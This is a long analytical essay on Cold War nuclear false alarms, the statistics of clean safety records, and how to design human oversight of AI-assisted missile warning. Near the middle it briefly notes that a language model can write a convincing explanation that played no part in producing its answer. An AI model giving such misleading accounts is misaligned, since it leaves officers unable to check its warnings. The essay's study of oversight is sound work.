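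| Oko, 1983 | Probably sunlight | Picture from the same satellites | Moderate | High | Under 5 minutes | None reported | Preliminary command |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Real rocket, launch notice not passed on | Satellites over US missile fields | Fairly high | Low | About 10 minutes, by one account | Disputed | Preliminary command |

The March 1980 alarm is the least known of these. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that launches from the launch site were "not unusual". But one missile's "fan" of possible landing places included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the Pentagon and NORAD called a conference.

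### Why officers disbelieved, and what they did next

Officers rejected a warning most easily when sensors that should have detected the missiles had not. On 21 June 1978, for example, a computer error at PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, led to a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference. PARCS tracks missiles near the end of their flight, so satellites and other radars should have detected a real attack first. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that the lack of earlier detections had made an attack very unlikely from the beginning.

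Absurd numbers also helped in June 1980, but perhaps less than the fact that the sensors detected no attack. The simulated attack of November 1979 looked far more convincing, yet officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems with it within 60 seconds. They took two to three minutes to recognise the crude errors of 3 June as false. The two times are not quite comparable, because noticing a problem comes before concluding that an alarm is false. Still, being able to check the sensors directly seems to have mattered more than how believable the display was.

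The more coherent picture led to stronger reactions. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado also had a coherent picture, and they had no separate source to contradict it.

One likely reason is what psychologists call the illusion of validity, which is confidence that comes from how well the evidence fits together rather than how reliable it is. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists it among four biases that affect leaders' decisions, along with overconfidence, the planning fallacy and the prominence effect.

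Procedures often continued after officers had stopped believing the warning. In June 1980, bomber crews stayed on alert and a command aircraft took off even after every command post had concluded that the data was wrong.

### Where the simple lessons fail

Most rules drawn from one of these cases would have been useless or harmful in another. A silent sensor was reassuring in 1979 and 1980, but in 1961 silence caused the alarm. A second type of sensor would have exposed the Moon's echo as a false alarm in 1960, but in 1995 it would have confirmed that a large rocket was climbing from Norway. A small number of missiles was reassuring in 1983 but not in 1995.

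Higher political tension didn't always bring a stronger response either. In 1983 Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive, Yuri Andropov had told the KGB that its main objective was "not to miss" preparations for one. Petrov still rejected the alarm within five minutes. In 1995 relations were good, yet a warning about one research rocket apparently reached a command centre in Moscow. The ten cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of tension, so they don't show that it is harmless.

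Lessons from the conventional shootdowns by the Patriot and Vincennes crews do not transfer directly to nuclear warning either. Unlike those crews, the officers who judged nuclear warnings could not launch missiles on the spot, so a single mistaken belief could do less damage.

### Safeguards, accidents, luck and posture

Hart, Goldwater and Brown credited people with catching the machine's errors. Marsh agreed, stressing that experienced staff evaluate the data at every step and that a separate computer system controls missile launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which is much more critical of US nuclear policy, partly agrees. It says several things would have to go wrong to cause a mistaken launch, and in most past incidents only one or two did. Forden writes that American and Russian missile crews have each come close to launching twice, but there is no good evidence that a leader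 considered ordering a launch in any of those four cases.

The layered-checks argument is weaker if the layers can fail together. Suppose a launch requires five safeguards to fail, and each fails in one alarm out of ten. If the failures are independent, all five will fail in one alarm out of 100,000. But if a crisis makes everyone more inclined to believe a warning, so that each safeguard fails half the time, all five will fail in one alarm out of 32. These numbers are invented, but they show how fear could be a common cause of failure among people, much as a shared computer can be among screens.

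Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* gives a more general reason for doubt. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are "normal" in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody planned and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Each particular accident is unlikely, but over a long enough period some accident is to be expected.

Sagan compared this with a more optimistic theory, which holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, duplicate critical parts, train people well and learn from mistakes. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the optimists. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the records and argued that the optimists' remedies can backfire. Extra safeguards make a system more complicated and can create new dangers, as the bombers watching Thule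 did. Organisations also learn poorly, because secrecy hides incidents and people protect their reputations. In the National Security Archive's summary of the argument, officials persuade themselves that the system is "foolproof".

One reply to Sagan is that a theory predicting an eventual accident is compatible with any number of safe years, so a government cannot use it to judge whether to expect one in ten years or ten thousand. The military also learned from the false alarms. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, which the Archive takes as a lesson from the November 1979 alarm. There were no Threat Assessment Conferences from 1981 to 1983, although the number of conferences about possible threats kept rising. Sagan's argument still partly holds, because fixing one fault did not prevent a different one. NORAD was still dealing with the November alarm when the chip failed in June.

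Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. In this view, a good outcome is poor evidence of control if it depended on circumstances that nobody controlled. Several cases fit. By chance, no Soviet missile test coincided with the alarm of November 1979, and Wright adds that a communications breakdown at that moment would also have made the alarm much more serious. The reflections of 1983 happened to produce only five apparent launches.

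However, luck is a poor explanation for June 1980. The same chip produced three false warnings within ten days, and nobody came near a launch. According to a White House memo written on the afternoon of the last warning, its data was "almost identical" to the previous set. Three good outcomes from the same fault suggest that officers could reliably reject that type of error, though they were lucky that the fault was so crude. Pelopidas's warning is therefore most persuasive about future alarms.

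Podvig mainly credits the Soviet posture, which did not require anyone to launch before the first explosions, so a false alarm could do limited harm even if everyone believed it. Podvig also notes that officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis and knew their warning system was unreliable. These two protections would be weaker in a real crisis or with a system the officers trusted.

Posture explains the American cases less well, because in 1979 and 1980 the president could have ordered a launch on sensor data. Bruce Blair thought that adopting this option in the late 1970s had weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress. In those years, officers provided the protection by resolving the alarms before they reached the president. Podvig's explanation still has an advantage over the others, because a posture that allows people to wait gives protection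 even when they misjudge the alarm. But it does so only while leaders follow it, and Russia's newer doctrine makes that less certain.

### What a clean record can prove

A clean record can be turned into an upper limit on the risk. If each alarm has the same chance *p* of leading to a mistaken launch, and the alarms are independent, then the chance that *n* of them pass without one is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

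The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability equal to 5%. If *p* were higher, a record as clean as the real one would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

There were four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980. Even if each had a 53% chance of ending in a mistaken launch, all four would have ended safely about one time in twenty. So those four successes, taken alone, cannot rule out a safeguard that fails more than half the time.

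Hart and Goldwater's figures for the conferences held to evaluate possible threats give a larger sample, 147 in 18 months. Marsh has the longest series, based on NORAD data:

| Year | Possible-threat conferences | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

The first column adds up to 999. The following upper bounds use these counts and some longer and shorter records.

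| Record without a mistaken launch | Highest chance compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 4 Threat Assessment Conferences, 1979–80 | 53% per conference |
| 6 Threat Assessment Conferences, 1977–83 | 39% per conference |
| 147 possible-threat conferences, January 1979 to June 1980 | 2% per conference, or about two launches a year |
| 999 possible-threat conferences, 1977–83 | 0.3% per conference, or about one launch every 2.3 years |
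| 66 years since the Thule alarm | 4.4% per year |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, and they are high because the records are short. They are not estimates, and nobody believes that the United States was averaging two mistaken launches a year in 1980. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of safe events. Doubling the record therefore roughly halves the limit, because a high risk would have had twice as many chances to cause a mistaken launch.

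An estimate of the annual risk depends on the number of years observed, regardless of how many conferences officers held in them. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a launch, under unchanged conditions. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That probability is far below 1% a year, and no government could confirm it by counting years without a launch.

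The 0.3% figure can also mislead, because it treats all 999 conferences alike. Most dealt with detections that officers soon explained. If those carried no risk, only the six serious conferences count as evidence, and the upper bound on the risk for each of them is 39%. It is reasonable to think the risk was much lower, but that judgement has to rely on knowledge of the procedures and of how officers behaved.

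### Why calm years say little about a crisis

The calculation also assumes that the chance of a launch stays the same from one alarm to the next. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines what happens if it varies. In its "Danger Calm" model, leaders might launch by mistake at any time, though more readily in a crisis, while in "Safe Calm" they would believe a warning only in a crisis. If Safe Calm is right, the quiet years would have passed without a launch however dangerous the crises were, so they provide no evidence about that danger.

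There are several reasons to expect a difference. In a crisis, NORAD would have accepted weaker evidence of an attack and treated the loss of a sensor as a sign of one. Russian procedures may shift similarly. Barrett and colleagues cite statements suggesting that Russia's satellites would then matter less, and that the system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, under stricter criteria. An analysis published by RAND notes that operators would also face more urgent questions, such as whether saboteurs had caused a communications failure.

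The record from severe crises is very short. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces spent 30 days at the second- or third-highest of five alert levels. Thirty days without a mistaken launch are compatible with a daily chance of such a launch as high as 9.5%. The United States also reached the third-highest level in October 1973 and on 11 September 2001, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that either was a comparable crisis between Washington and Moscow.

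They therefore had almost no data for one of the most important numbers in their model, the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false warning. They began by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. For calm periods they counted one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket, whose peaceful outcome lowered the average to 33%. They had no case for crises, so that average stayed at 50%. Both figures mostly reflect the lack of data. Even the one case is doubtful, since Yeltsin probably did not confer with the generals during the flight, and without it the figure for calm periods would return to 50%.

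### Gaps in the record

The published American counts are incomplete. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody kept records of false messages caused by computer or communications faults, although NORAD's spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. Podvig points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that these messages were in addition to the thousands of conferences that followed a real physical signal.

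The meaning of the counts also changed. Marsh attributes the rise in possible-threat conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. NORAD's commander had also become less likely to call a Threat Assessment Conference if the sensor site did not confirm the launch. The zeros for these conferences after 1980 may therefore reflect better equipment, a stricter rule or both. Marsh is unreliable in saying that the sensor sites saw no sign of a launch in any of the six earlier conferences. In October 1979 the Mount Hebo radar itself reported a launch, and in March 1980 the missiles were real.

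There is very little data for later years. Barrett and colleagues still used the counts from 1977 to 1983 in the model they published thirty years later. Details of individual alarms have also emerged slowly. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published records of several alarms from the late 1970s for the first time. It also included a 1976 agreement between Washington and Moscow on emergency messages, which may have been entirely secret until 2013.

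The Soviet record is worse, with no known count of alarms. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. In the list published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Alan Phillips suspects that many mishaps remain hidden because people wanted to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. Both could be right, since a unit can conceal a small mistake more easily than an alarm that reached the General Staff.

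These gaps bias the record in both directions. Leaving out routine alarms makes the number of safely handled warnings look too small, while leaving out near misses makes the system look too safe. The count of zero mistaken launches is reliable, because a launch would have been impossible to hide. It still needs careful interpretation, because a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record, so anyone calculating the risk is in a world where no such war has happened.

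Almost all of this evidence also comes from two countries. Wheeler and Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management no longer hold in a world with more nuclear rivals and faster-changing technology. McDermott adds that many leaders of newer nuclear powers face fewer institutional constraints, which gives their personal biases more influence. The American cases mostly show how officers act when they have time to consult one another and sensors of their own to check, so they are much weaker evidence of how a leader with neither would act.

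## Designing human oversight of rapid warnings

The officers who rejected false alarms usually had a second source to check, someone to telephone and no need to fire at once. Engineers building a new warning system can preserve those advantages or accidentally remove them. The eight measures below all have some support in the record, but for most of them the support comes from only one or two incidents, and nobody has tried any of them in a real nuclear attack.

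### Raw data by a separate path

An officer can check a computer's assessment only against data the computer has not processed. SAC and the Pentagon had such data in 1979 and 1980 because some sensors sent it to them directly. With an AI system, the equivalent is to send satellite and radar data to the officer's screen without passing it through the model.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that decision-makers never depend on AI alone, and suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This would guard against errors in one set of training data but not against a misleading sensor, because every algorithm would receive the same bad input, such as glare from a cloud. Higgins also wants warning systems to keep working if the AI fails. That requires people to keep practising a job the AI normally does, and the training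 costs money and is easy to cut.

The United States is adding networks of many smaller satellites to its few large ones. Hays points out that these networks lack the certification that nuclear warning systems have needed, and asks how much weight to give their data. A cautious answer would be to use uncertified data to prompt a check or cast doubt on a warning, but never as the second-sensor confirmation of one.

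A separate path does not help if the sensor is misleading, as in 1983, or if nobody at the post can interpret the sensor's data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that indicate a malfunction. This would work better for a broken component than for the Soviet satellite of 1983, which was apparently working as designed.

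### Test messages that live equipment rejects

The test data of November 1979 and the line-check messages of June 1980 both had the same format as a real attack report. A safer design makes test messages incompatible with real ones. For example, NORAD's later line checks had no field for missile numbers. Exercise data could also have its own encryption keys, so that live terminals could not read it.

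A separate test computer is an even better safeguard. NORAD had asked for one before the 1979 alarm but didn't get it, because of money and priority rather than technology. According to Hart and Goldwater, officials later completed approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months in under two months, and the test facility began operating in September 1980.

Separating test systems from live ones has its own risks. A test system can gradually diverge from the live one, so that new software passes its tests and then fails in service. Labels can also be wrong, and the more dangerous error is marking a real warning as an exercise. If a fault or an intruder did this, live terminals would discard the warning, so they should at least alert someone to whatever they reject. No message format would have helped in Hawaii in 2018, because the misleading words came over the telephone.

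### Grounds and uncertainty

A display should show separately whether an object is a missile and whether it is part of an attack. Agahi reports that in 2024 the American defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Such software could remove many false tracks, but it would not have shown Russian officers in 1995 what the Norwegian research rocket was for. Agahi warns that AI may lack the political and military context needed to assess whether an object is part of an attack.

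Officers also need the evidence behind each answer. The officers in 1980 relied on missile counts and on sensors that had detected nothing, and the West Point cadets rarely followed bad advice when they could check it against a visual guide. Hays recommends AI systems whose reasoning people can follow step by step, and independent teams that try to make those systems fail. Hays suggests showing leaders the trade-offs between several courses of action instead of a choice between two. These recommendations are sensible but are not experimental findings.

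Explanations can mislead too, because a language model can write a convincing reason that had no part in producing its answer. An explanation helps an officer check a warning only if it gives details the officer can look up, such as which satellite detected a plume, where and when.

Uncertainty is also hard to present. A frightened leader who hears that the probability is between 40% and 95% may remember only the 95%.

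### A recognised way to distrust the system

On 3 June 1980, officers had no procedure for reporting that they no longer trusted their displays. A "system suspect" declaration could fill this gap by letting an officer report that one channel was no longer evidence for or against an attack. The declaration would pause every step that depended on that channel, alert the other command posts, and require someone to find independent evidence before the procedure could resume.

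Other cases support giving people on the spot the power to stop a launch. In 2003, the officers of Patriot's Alpha battery examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. In January 1984, a faulty guidance computer falsely indicated that an American Minuteman missile was about to launch itself, and security forces parked a truck on the silo lid, a safeguard that did not depend on the computer. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real danger.

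Su and colleagues mention a commitment that technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Often described as a "kill switch", it would apply if an AI model's risks became intolerable, and a similar mechanism could serve as a fail-safe in nuclear systems. For early warning, though, isolating the suspect channel would be safer than switching everything off, which would leave a country partly blind.

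An enemy might exploit the declaration by planting obviously false data just before a real attack, which is close to what Hart and Goldwater feared. To guard against this, the pause could expire after a few minutes unless a second post, with its own data, agreed to extend it. A more likely failure is that nobody would use the declaration. Petrov received a reprimand after his correct decision, and officers who expect the same will find it safer to follow the checklist.

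### Separate people to judge and to respond

When Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms, one proposal was to give Strategic Air Command responsibility for the whole warning system. They asked a number of people whether the command that would fight a nuclear war should also decide whether one had begun. Everyone they asked thought the two jobs should stay separate, but the senators found "little or no formal study" of the question and called for more.

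The incidents give the intuition some support. SAC had a reason to act on weak evidence because it would lose its bombers if it reacted too late, while NORAD had no bombers to protect. On 6 June 1980, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft 90 seconds before NORAD formally replied that there was no attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had to judge whether a missile was coming while believing that it was aimed at them.

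The same principle suggests that a model that assesses a warning should not also recommend how to respond. Hays rates AI crisis advice as high-risk if leaders treat it as authoritative under time pressure, but rates AI that monitors the health of sensors and communications as low-risk.

Separating the people who assess a warning from those who respond to it adds delay, because one group has to explain its conclusion to the other. It can also leave those who respond with a conclusion but not the evidence for it. They still need some data of their own. In 1961 SAC depended so heavily on NORAD that one failed switch cut it off from both NORAD and the radars.

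### Reversible steps, as an adversary would see them

Every step that American forces took in response to the false alarms was reversible. A good procedure would state which steps each level of evidence permits, and would keep the irreversible ones slow. Hays gives the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, and notes that their designers slowed the process to leave time for human oversight.

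Some steps are less reversible than they look. The Soviet preliminary command did not itself launch missiles, but it made a launch possible and could pass authority to a reserve command post. Planners should therefore consider what a step allows to happen next as well as whether they can undo it. Precautions can also cause accidents, as the B-52 crash near Thule showed.

An adversary may mistake a precaution for preparation to attack, because bombers warming up in response to a faulty chip look the same from outside as bombers about to strike. Planners could reduce this risk by taking the least visible step first, such as moving a leader's deputy before starting hundreds of engines, and by telling the other government what is happening.

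Su and colleagues suggest rules of behaviour for military AI modelled on two US-Soviet agreements, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Under a similar agreement, the two sides could report alerts caused by technical faults through the centres that already exchange launch notices, though these reports, like launch notices, could be false.

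### Training with false and ambiguous alarms

If every exercise ends in a full-scale attack, officers learn that a realistic display means war. Exercises should therefore include broken sensors, harmless rockets and cases that remain unclear when time runs out. The laboratory evidence suggests that people check automated advice more carefully after seeing it fail, but it does not show how long the effect lasts.

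The difficult choice in designing training is what share of the alarms should represent real attacks. In service nearly every alarm is false, but officers who train on that proportion might stop taking alarms seriously. If half the training alarms represent real attacks, officers may come to expect attacks far too often. One solution is to assess how well officers checked the evidence, whether or not the scenario is an attack. An officer who noticed that two screens shared a computer and waited for the radar should pass even if the scenario was an attack.

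AI could improve such training, and Hays counts simulators that imitate an adversary as a low-risk use. But these simulators would produce the kind of realistic attack data that got into NORAD's live system in 1979, so they need to run on separate equipment. Officers also know when they are in a simulator. A surprise drill like Hawaii's can keep them from knowing it is a drill, but it risks causing a real alert.

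### Records of near misses

Six days before the alarm of 3 June 1980, displays at SAC and the alternate command post had shown thousands of missiles for a few seconds. With a shared log, every duty officer would have known this when similar numbers appeared on 3 June. The Patriot units in Kuwait could likewise have learned of the false tracks that a battery in Jordan saw before the 2003 war.

Investigating one fault can also reveal others. Hart and Goldwater report that after the June alarms, Air Force technicians checked more than 400 circuits, with over 3,000 wires, in NORAD's computer system and corrected the wiring errors they found. Software makes some investigations easier, because engineers can rerun an event if the warning system saved its inputs and the exact version of the model. They could not do this with the test data of 1979. It also requires working recorders, and none of the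 data recorders in the Patriot battalion worked.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing such records. A list of the conditions that make a sensor err is useful to an enemy, and commanders dislike publicising their mistakes. Rival governments might still exchange general descriptions, such as the angle of sunlight that caused a satellite's false alarm. Independent reviewers within one country can see more. Su and colleagues recommend that fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces, like the one the United States conducted in 2022, include technical failures of AI models.

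### Launch on warning and alert levels

All eight measures take time. An officer who has to find independent data, question a model and consult another post may need several minutes, and launch on warning limits the time available. Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, quotes Bruce Blair describing the process as "going to war by checklist". Lewis doubts that "hair trigger" is a helpful phrase but shares Blair's concern about how commanders would perform under such pressure.

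Governments could gain time in two ways. One is to keep missiles ready but wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before firing. The other is to lower alert levels by making missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads separately.

*Launch Under Attack*, a 2023 War on the Rocks article by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for waiting. They simulated Russian attacks on America's 400 silo-based missiles, running each of four scenarios 10,000 times. They assumed every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia aimed one warhead at each silo, and about 102 survived when it used all its deployed ballistic missiles. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles.

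By the article's calculation, an American launch on warning would need 300 missiles to attack Russia's nuclear forces, leaving 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, there would be no point in hitting empty silos, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover those other targets. This is slightly too simple, because Russia's three bomber bases would still be worth attacking and, on the article's own assumptions, would require 12 warheads. A surviving missile is also useful only if someone can still send it an order. But these corrections are small compared with the 1,000 submarine warheads.

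Montoya and Kemp add that no sensor can detect whether an incoming warhead is armed, so even a perfectly tracked missile might be a test or an accident. They also point out that firing before the first explosion would not reduce the number of explosions on American soil.

Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, both specialists with military backgrounds, replied in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* that the option's main purpose is deterrence. Russian planners cannot know whether their warheads would hit full silos or empty ones, so an attack looks less attractive. If American missiles were slow to launch, Russia could fire a smaller first wave, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and then fire again. Lowther and Williams also warn that a surprise attack could destroy submarines in port and most of the bombers, which have not been on daily nuclear alert since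 1991.

The argument about a second wave is a strong objection to lowering alert levels but a much weaker one to a policy of waiting, because missiles that were still ready could be launched between the two waves. Most of the uncertainty would also remain, since Russia could not verify an American promise to wait. Lowther and Williams reply that only taking the missiles off alert would demonstrate the commitment. Such a demonstration matters if the aim is to reassure Russia, but a president who only wants to avoid acting on a false alarm does not need one.

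Redundant safeguards worked in every past incident, but the record is too short to show that the risk is small.

Lowering alert levels would protect against impulsive orders as well as false alarms, because it could add hours or days before a launch. In a crisis, however, each side might race to ready its missiles again, and each would see the other's preparations as a threat. Agreed limits with inspections would reduce that danger, but New START has expired without a replacement. Waiting is therefore easier to defend, since a country can adopt it alone and reverse it if its forces become more vulnerable.

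Waiting also requires sensors, command posts and communications that keep working during an attack. American sensors for detecting nuclear explosions are mostly on GPS satellites, and Hays writes that their modernisation has lagged. Lowther and Williams endorse Montoya and Kemp's aim of a force that can absorb a first strike without rushing anyone's decision, but disagree with them about whether the United States already has one. Lowther and Williams want mobile missiles, more deeply buried facilities and dispersed bombers.

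The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review states that the United States can launch under attack but "does not rely on" doing so. Three former heads of US Strategic Command have called for abandoning the option.

Elsewhere the trend is towards faster launches. Su and colleagues find that states appear increasingly committed to fast-launch postures, despite experts' doubts. A retired Chinese rocket-force officer wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, and India has reportedly negotiated to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia. Gorgoń argues in *Launch on warning* (2026) that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. Designers of warning systems should therefore expect some leaders to have only minutes to decide.

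### Seven minutes and a 92% probability

Suppose that during a crisis, an AI system reports a 92% probability of an attack by five missiles. Radar could confirm the report in four minutes. The leader has seven minutes to decide whether to launch the country's missiles before the attack arrives. The country has 400 missiles in silos, more on submarines at sea, and command aircraft that can send orders.

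| Minute | Poor design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The screen shows "attack: 92%" and asks for approval to retaliate | The screen shows five detections by one satellite, and that radar cannot see the objects yet. It offers only precautions |
| 0 to 2 | The officer calls two other posts, which also have 92% because they use the same model | The officer checks the satellite's picture by the direct line and asks about tests, exercises and launch notices |
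| 2 to 4 | Staff read out strike options while a clock counts down | The leader hears what is known and unknown. A deputy boards a command aircraft, and officials call the other government |
| 4 | The software adds the radar result to its percentage | The officer sees the radar result separately, with a note of whether the radar is working |
| 4 to 7 | The leader has to approve or reject before the clock runs out | The leader can let the deadline pass and still order retaliation later |

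The officer should first ask what the 92% assumes. On the illustrative figures used earlier, one alarm in a crisis has only a 15% chance of being real. For the same alarm to justify 92%, the chance of an attack that day would have to be about 6% before the alarm. Alternatively, the system would have to produce a serious false alarm only about once in 32 years, far less often than the one in the example. A new AI system has no record long enough to show that. Nor can anyone test whether its 92% warnings are right 92% of the time, because there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to compare them with.

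The officer should next ask whether the estimate already accounts for there being only five missiles. If it does not, and small numbers are nine times as common in false alarms as in real attacks, as the earlier example assumed, the probability of an attack falls from 92% to about 56%. The officer should also ask whether the satellite and the radar share any equipment or software, and whether another satellite should have seen the launches.

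Launching before the fourth minute would be premature, even if these questions are still unsettled. The radar result will arrive with three minutes left, so the leader loses nothing by waiting for it, whatever the true probability.

If a working radar shows nothing when it should have detected the missiles, even an accurate 92% probability of attack falls to about 37%, and the more realistic 15% falls to under 1%. The officer should be able to declare the satellite channel suspect and stop the procedure. If the radar has failed, the officer should report its result as unknown, not as a sign of sabotage.

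Suppose instead that the radar confirms the missiles. Starting from 15%, and allowing for 1 false alarm in 100 to come from a component that both channels share, the probability rises to about 94%. The attack is now probably real, but that does not settle whether to launch. Launching at once is better than waiting only if:

probability of attack × harm from waiting if it is real > probability of a false alarm × harm from launching by mistake

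If the probability of a real attack were 94%, launching would be justified only if waiting during a real attack did at least one-sixteenth as much harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Five missiles cannot make waiting that harmful. Even if each carried ten warheads and every warhead destroyed a silo, 350 silo-based missiles would survive, along with the submarines. Launching early would also not stop the five missiles from landing.

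The best argument for haste is that the five missiles might be aimed at the leader and the command posts. That is a reason to use the seven minutes to get a successor and a command aircraft to safety, which preserves the ability to retaliate if the attack is real and does little harm if it is not. The choice would be harder, however well the display was designed, if the radar confirmed hundreds of missiles and the country had few weapons that could survive them.

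### When a person's approval is worth having

Under the poor design, a person still approves the launch, so a government could claim to have kept a human in the loop. The protection this provides depends on whether the person would reject false warnings more often than real ones.

Human approval is a useful check only if the approver is more likely to accept real warnings than false ones. If an approver accepts 95% of both, approval does not change the odds that an attack is under way, and the extra step only adds a small chance of blocking a justified response. If independent data enables the same person to accept 95% of real warnings but only 5% of false ones, approval multiplies those odds by 19.

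An approver needs time, independent information and authority, and two of the three are not enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but had only a minute to decide and could not see the wider air traffic. The Hawaii officer could have declined to click "yes", but had only a misleading telephone call to go on. On 3 June 1980 SAC had apparently already heard NORAD's denial, but the duty controller's orders did not allow acting on it.

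Adding people does not necessarily help. American procedures require two people to carry out critical steps, and missile crews verify that a launch order is authentic. These rules protect against a rogue officer or a forged message. But a genuine order based on a false warning will pass every check, because none of the checks tests whether an attack is happening.

A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons comes closer to defining meaningful control. Su and colleagues summarise it as requiring that operators have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and that they can exercise judgement, limit or change its task, and switch it off. The list omits time, which may be the hardest condition to meet in nuclear warning. Su and colleagues also cite experts who think promises of human control without benchmarks offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

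One possible benchmark is an exercise that gives approvers both real and false warnings, with the deadlines and data they would have on duty, and records how often they accept each kind. If they accept both at nearly the same rate, the approval step is not working as a safeguard, and they need more time, better evidence or more freedom to refuse.
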